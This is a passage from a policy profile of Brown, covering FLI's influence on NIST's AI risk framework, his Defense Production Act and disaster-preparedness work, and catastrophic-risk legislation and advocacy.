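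The last of these requests was about risks that scientists do not yet understand well. NIST had suggested that the first version of the framework leave out any aspects of trustworthiness that were not "sufficiently developed". This alarmed FLI because researchers often identify a problem before they can measure or fix it. Its example was underspecification, in which several versions of a model do equally well in tests but behave differently in real use. FLI proposed that the framework at least warn readers about such risks, much as the Food and Drug Administration issues safety alerts about medicines.

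NIST did not adopt the formal commitment that FLI proposed, but version 1.0 addresses the main worry. NIST wrote that being unable to measure a risk does not imply that the risk is either high or low, and it encouraged organizations to track emerging risks. This sensibly corrects the common habit of treating an unmeasured risk as zero, although it is much less than a system of alerts.

### How much credit FLI and Brown deserve

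The shared wording is strong evidence that NIST used FLI's text in the concept paper. NIST said it had drawn on the many responses to its request. FLI's was number 45 on NIST's alphabetical list. The next was from GCRI, which Brown had also advised and which had responded a day before FLI. The two groups might have shared a draft, but the wording would still have come from Brown or people he worked with.

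His influence on version 1.0 is much less certain. FLI asked in January 2022 for clear guidance on when to stop development. But the concept paper had already mentioned stopping as a possible decision, and other groups wanted the framework to deal with catastrophic risk. In April 2022 the Centre for the Governance of AI asked for more emphasis on unlikely, high-impact risks, "especially catastrophic risks to society".

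Researchers at Berkeley were at least as persistent as FLI. They responded to NIST at every stage. In June 2022, two months before the advice to stop appeared, Barrett, Hendrycks and colleagues' *Actionable Guidance for High-Consequence AI Risk Management* (2022) offered detailed guidance on catastrophic risks for the framework. When the second draft came out, the group urged NIST to keep the new sentence, pointing out in UC Berkeley's *Response to NIST AI RMF 2nd Draft and Initial Playbook* (2022) that NIST's older guide to assessing security risks already included a "catastrophic adverse effect" on its scale. This was a clever argument to make to a standards agency because it presented catastrophic risk as part of NIST's normal practice.

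These groups were allies. Anthony Barrett, who led the Berkeley work, had co-founded GCRI, and FLI called the Berkeley researchers its colleagues. NIST may have found the idea more credible because several organizations raised it, but that also makes it impossible to say whose comment was decisive. Brown can reasonably take a large share of the credit for the 2021 passage and a smaller, unknown share for the sentence in version 1.0.

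### Adoption and revision

The Future of Life Institute's *Statement Regarding the Release of NIST's AI RMF* (2023) called the framework a "global public good" but added that "incentives are needed" to get companies to use it. It suggested that major AI conferences could require compliance from people submitting papers, insurers could offer better coverage to companies that used the framework, governments could favor those companies as suppliers, and the public could regard them more highly.

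FLI had raised the issue in 2021, when it told NIST that organizations follow soft law for three main reasons: they see it as a warning of binding law, they hope to prevent such a law, or they benefit directly from following it. The first two reasons depend on a credible threat of legislation, and in early 2023 that threat was weak in Washington.

States later gave companies some legal incentives to use NIST's work. A Texas law in force since January 2026 can protect a company from liability if it discovers its own violation and substantially follows NIST's generative AI profile or a similar framework. But following the profile is still voluntary, as is following the advice to stop when catastrophic risks are present. The federal bills of 2026 would go much further by letting the government block dangerous models.

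The text of the framework may also change. In its AI Action Plan of July 2025, the Trump administration told NIST to remove references to misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion. By August 2026 NIST was working on a revised version. The plan did not list catastrophic risk for removal, but the 2020 act does not require NIST to mention it, so the agency is free to drop the sentence about it.

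## Pressing the government to prepare for catastrophes

Guidance like NIST's is meant to prevent catastrophes. Before he joined the Future of Life Institute (FLI), Brown spent about ten years working on what the government should do when prevention fails.

At the Congressional Research Service, Brown explained the national preparedness system to Congress in *Presidential Policy Directive 8 and the National Preparedness System* (2011). President Obama had signed the directive that March. It covered terrorism, natural disasters and accidents in a single system, an approach emergency managers call all-hazards planning. For example, a city that can find 500 extra hospital beds can use them after an earthquake or a bombing, so its planners do not have to guess which will happen.

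Three years later, in *Preparing for Disasters*, Brown (2014) told Congress about a new Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) report on how ready the country was. His list of hazards already included viral pandemics.

His best-known subject at CRS was the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the president direct private industry in emergencies. *The Defense Production Act of 1950* (Brown and Else, 2014) traces the law to the Korean War, when President Truman wanted powers like those the government had held in World War II. The original act also let him ration goods and fix wages and prices. Congress dropped those powers in 1953 but later widened the meaning of "national defense" to include homeland security and domestic emergencies, so a president can now use the act in a pandemic or after a hurricane.

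### How the Defense Production Act works

Three parts of the act remain. Title I lets the government place priority orders, which companies must accept and fill before other customers' orders. Suppose a factory makes 1,000 ventilators a month and has promised them all to private hospitals. If the government orders 600, the hospitals will get only 400. This doesn't increase the country's supply of ventilators, but it lets officials send 600 to the places that need them most.

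Title III lets the government increase the total by lending the factory money, promising to buy its future output or installing equipment there, so that it can eventually make 1,500 a month. This takes time, which is a good reason to identify likely shortages before a disaster.

Among other powers, Title VII allows voluntary agreements, under which competing companies can plan together for a crisis in ways that antitrust law would otherwise often forbid. It also allows a National Defense Executive Reserve of industry volunteers who train in advance and join the government in an emergency.

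### COVID-19 and the failure to plan

In *The Defense Production Act and the Failure to Prepare for Catastrophic Incidents*, Brown argued that the government had neglected nearly all these powers. The national security website War on the Rocks published the essay on 14 April 2020, when officials were improvising ways to use the act against COVID-19.

Brown had seen something similar in April 2009, when early data from Mexico suggested that a new flu virus, H1N1, might kill between 1% and 10% of the people it infected. He was then a junior analyst at the Department of Transportation and had to help work out how the act might be used. The virus turned out to be much milder, though it still killed an estimated 12,469 Americans within a year. He hoped the scare would make the country prepare.

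It did not, and Brown blamed federal agencies under presidents of both parties. In 2009 Congress gave six of them until July 2010 to write rules for using Title I. The Department of Transportation finished in October 2012 and the Department of Health and Human Services in 2015. The Department of Defense, which had to write the rule for water resources, still had not finished when Brown wrote his essay. He said the other five rules were little more than copies of one that the Department of Commerce first wrote in 1984. Industry was no more interested, and no company commented on the transportation or health rule, although either could change how a whole industry operated in a crisis.

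In 2014 Congress tried to get senior officials to pay attention by requiring them to sign a statement that they agreed with an annual report on Title I. But in the 2019 report, the health department described its rule as a draft, even though it had finished the rule four years earlier.

Brown thought agencies were even less prepared to use the other powers. At CRS he had spent "many fruitless hours" looking for any plan to use Title III in a crisis, and as far as he knew none existed. FEMA had not substantially updated its regulation on voluntary agreements since 1981, and the only two programs that used such agreements were for moving military cargo by sea. No agency had an executive reserve.

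These details make a strong case that agencies neglected the act. They are weaker evidence that better plans would have changed the course of the pandemic, because Brown did not estimate how many more masks or ventilators the country would have had. He was also generous in saying that Congress was not at fault, since it had set a deadline with no penalty for missing it and then responded to the delay by demanding signatures. Brown had helped to write the transportation rule himself, so he was not a detached critic of the agencies.

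His main proposal was to start with voluntary agreements, which companies and officials could use to practice using Titles I and III for a particular need, such as making medical supplies or restoring the electrical grid. He also wanted agencies to set up executive reserves and train many more local volunteers for disasters.

Brown's other proposals were meant to help a government, or even humanity, keep going after a much worse disaster. He pointed out that many agencies had struggled to let staff work from home in a fairly slow-moving pandemic, so they were probably unready for a sudden disaster. He wanted them to rely more on modern communications and less on bunkers. He also suggested investing in projects like the Svalbard Global Seed Vault, an Arctic store of crop seeds that could help people restart farming after a global catastrophe.

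Brown expected the pandemic to create pressure to prepare only for biological threats, and argued for all-hazards planning instead. He listed AI among future dangers but did not explain in the essay how the Defense Production Act would help with it. The act could help after an AI-assisted cyberattack on the power grid by speeding up delivery of replacement transformers. It would be much less useful against a misaligned AGI, because the problem would not be a shortage of goods.

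### The act since 2020

FEMA soon did part of what Brown had recommended. In August 2020 it set up a voluntary agreement for making and distributing medical supplies in a pandemic. There is no evidence that his essay prompted this, and FEMA would have known about the shortages without it.

The act has since become much more prominent, though mostly for purposes other than disaster planning. The reporting rules in President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI relied on a Title VII power to survey industry. President Trump has used Title III mainly for minerals and energy. Roll Call's *Defense Production Act funds steered to GOP-backed energy projects* (2026) reported that his administration was spending from a $1 billion fund Congress created in 2025, including $42 million for a gas pipeline and up to $425 million for coal plants. In October 2026 he invoked the act again to increase oil production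 (Jeyaretnam, *Trump Invokes Defense Production Act to Boost Oil Production*, 2026).

This is awkward for Brown's argument that the act should cover a wide range of threats. A broad definition of national defense lets officials prepare for unfamiliar disasters, but it also lets them fund projects they favor for other reasons. *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act*, an article from Marine Corps University, makes a complaint close to Brown's, that the government's recent use of the act has been inconsistent and unevenly coordinated. The article suggests a more permanent body to coordinate the act's use and a clearer line between emergency and routine purposes.

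Meanwhile, Congress has renewed the act through short extensions. It lapsed in October 2025 and Congress revived it in November, according to Taxpayers for Common Sense, a budget watchdog. In December Congress extended it to September 2026. The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Division B—Authorizing Extensions* (2026), a draft section of a stopgap spending law, would extend the act to 11 December 2026. The president signed the stopgap law on 2 September, according to GovConWire's *New CR Blocks New Defense Production Starts*. He was still using the act in late October, so the extension evidently took effect.

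Most of the act's powers will therefore expire on 11 December unless Congress extends them again. Short extensions make it harder for agencies and companies to plan years ahead, but they don't justify neglecting voluntary agreements. Congress has made the antitrust protection for some of those agreements permanent, as Brown and Else noted in 2014.

A House bill would extend the act to 2031 and require some of the planning that Brown wanted. The Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026) explains that agencies would have to report their strategies for using the act and work toward a single system for priority orders. The president could use Title I only in a declared national emergency, natural disaster or public health emergency. This restriction would prevent some routine uses but might delay orders in the first days of an outbreak, before anyone has declared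 an emergency. A House committee approved the bill 41–0 in April, but as of August there was no companion bill in the Senate.

### How much risk to accept

Two months before the essay, Brown used another idea from emergency management on the Future of Life Institute podcast with Nicolas Moës. He said that the United States largely builds its dams and flood walls to withstand a flood with a 1% chance of happening each year, while other countries make very different choices. He expected governments to differ in the same way over how much risk to accept from new technology, such as how many deaths from self-driving cars.

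His description fits American levees better than dams, since engineers usually design a large dam above a town for a much rarer flood. But countries do choose different levels of protection. For many years, the Netherlands designed the sea defenses of its most populous provinces for a flood with a 1 in 10,000 chance of happening each year.

The risk of such a flood is an example of what FLI later called accrued risk, in which a small yearly chance adds up over time. If each year is independent, a 1% yearly chance of a flood means the chance of at least one in 30 years, the length of a typical American mortgage, is 1 − 0.99^30, or about 26%. Under the Dutch standard, the 30-year chance is only 0.3%.

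The most useful lesson for AI is that every government accepts some level of risk, whether or not it chooses one openly. A published standard at least lets people argue about whether it is too low. In the flood example, the builder of a levee may live far from the river. An AI company that sets its own risk limit, as NIST's framework often allows, may likewise impose most of the risk on others.

The arithmetic works less well for AI. Moës replied that the forces of nature are quite easy to quantify, but AI policy deals with social forces. Engineers can estimate the chance of a flood from decades of river measurements, while nobody has a comparable record of AI catastrophes. The calculation also assumes that the risk stays the same from year to year, but AI changes much faster than most rivers, so a single yearly figure would soon be out of date. If the yearly chance rose from 1% to 2% after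 15 years, the chance over 30 years would be about 36% instead of 26%.

Moës's own example was Facebook, which many people expected to fail because they thought nobody would want to put pictures of themselves online. That example is really about changing attitudes, which create a further difficulty for Brown's comparison. Even if experts could measure an AI system's risk perfectly, the public might accept a risk in ten years that it would reject today.

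Flood planning is also a limited guide to global catastrophes. A flooded town can expect help from the next county, the state and eventually the federal government. After a nuclear war or an extreme pandemic, the people who would normally send help might need it themselves.

### The Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act

In 2022, Rob Portman and Gary Peters, the senior Republican and Democrat on the Senate's homeland security committee, introduced a bill to create a committee of federal agencies that would study global catastrophic risk. The Federation of American Scientists welcomed the bill in *A Step Forward in Mitigating Existential Threats*. Congress removed the proposed committee, gave its work to the Secretary of Homeland Security and the head of FEMA, and passed the revised bill that December as part of the annual defense act.

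The law requires an assessment of global catastrophic and existential risk over the next 30 years, with a first report due within a year and another every ten years. The assessment must cover pandemics, nuclear war, asteroids and comets, supervolcanoes, sudden climate change and new technologies. The government must also write a strategy for meeting basic needs, such as food, water and shelter, after a catastrophe, and then test that strategy in an exercise. These requirements give officials a legal reason to plan for disasters they might otherwise dismiss as too unlikely or too strange, but they put no duty on AI developers.

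RAND, a research organization that does much of its work for the government, carried out the assessment. In *Global Catastrophic Risk Assessment*, Willis, Narayanan and colleagues (2024) studied the hazards named in the law and treated AI as the new technology of most concern. They found that the overall risk had grown in recent years and would probably keep growing over the next decade, mainly because of human activity. They thought AI could cause harm of its own and make other dangers worse, including nuclear war and pandemics.

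Their work faced the difficulty that Moës had described. Scientists can use craters and sky surveys to estimate how often large asteroids hit the Earth, but estimates of the risk from AI depend heavily on expert judgment, so the two are hard to rank against each other. The assessment is still useful, because officials have to divide their attention among these risks even when the evidence is uneven.

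It is unclear how far the government has got with the strategy and the exercise. In March 2025 President Trump ordered a larger role for states and local governments in preparing for disasters. That may work well for floods and storms, but a state cannot manage a global catastrophe alone, and the 2022 law gives the main responsibility to federal officials.

There is no documented evidence that Brown helped write or pass the law. He led FLI's US policy work at the time, and his 2020 essay had called for better preparation for global catastrophic and existential risks, so he may well have supported it. But the similarity between the essay and the law is much weaker evidence of his influence than NIST's use of FLI's wording. Strategies and exercises are standard tools of emergency management, and congressional staff could easily have thought of them without him.

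### Global Shield

Brown reportedly joined Global Shield after FLI, though this is unconfirmed. Global Shield also presses governments to prepare for catastrophes of every kind. It is unrelated to the Global Shield against Climate Risks, a climate insurance program.

Founders Pledge helped launch Global Shield with a $550,000 grant to fill what it called an urgent funding gap. Open Philanthropy, a large grantmaker, recommended two grants totaling $2.32 million over two years for work that would begin in the United States and Australia. In September 2024, Global Shield held a policy summit on global catastrophic risk that members of Congress attended.

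Global Shield also works on the preparedness of American allies. Jobe Solomon leads its work on Article 3 of the NATO treaty, which commits members to maintain their ability to resist an attack, according to a profile by RUSI, a British defense think tank. Solomon previously worked on European security at the Pentagon, and wants to turn members' promises about resilience into measurable, enforceable standards.
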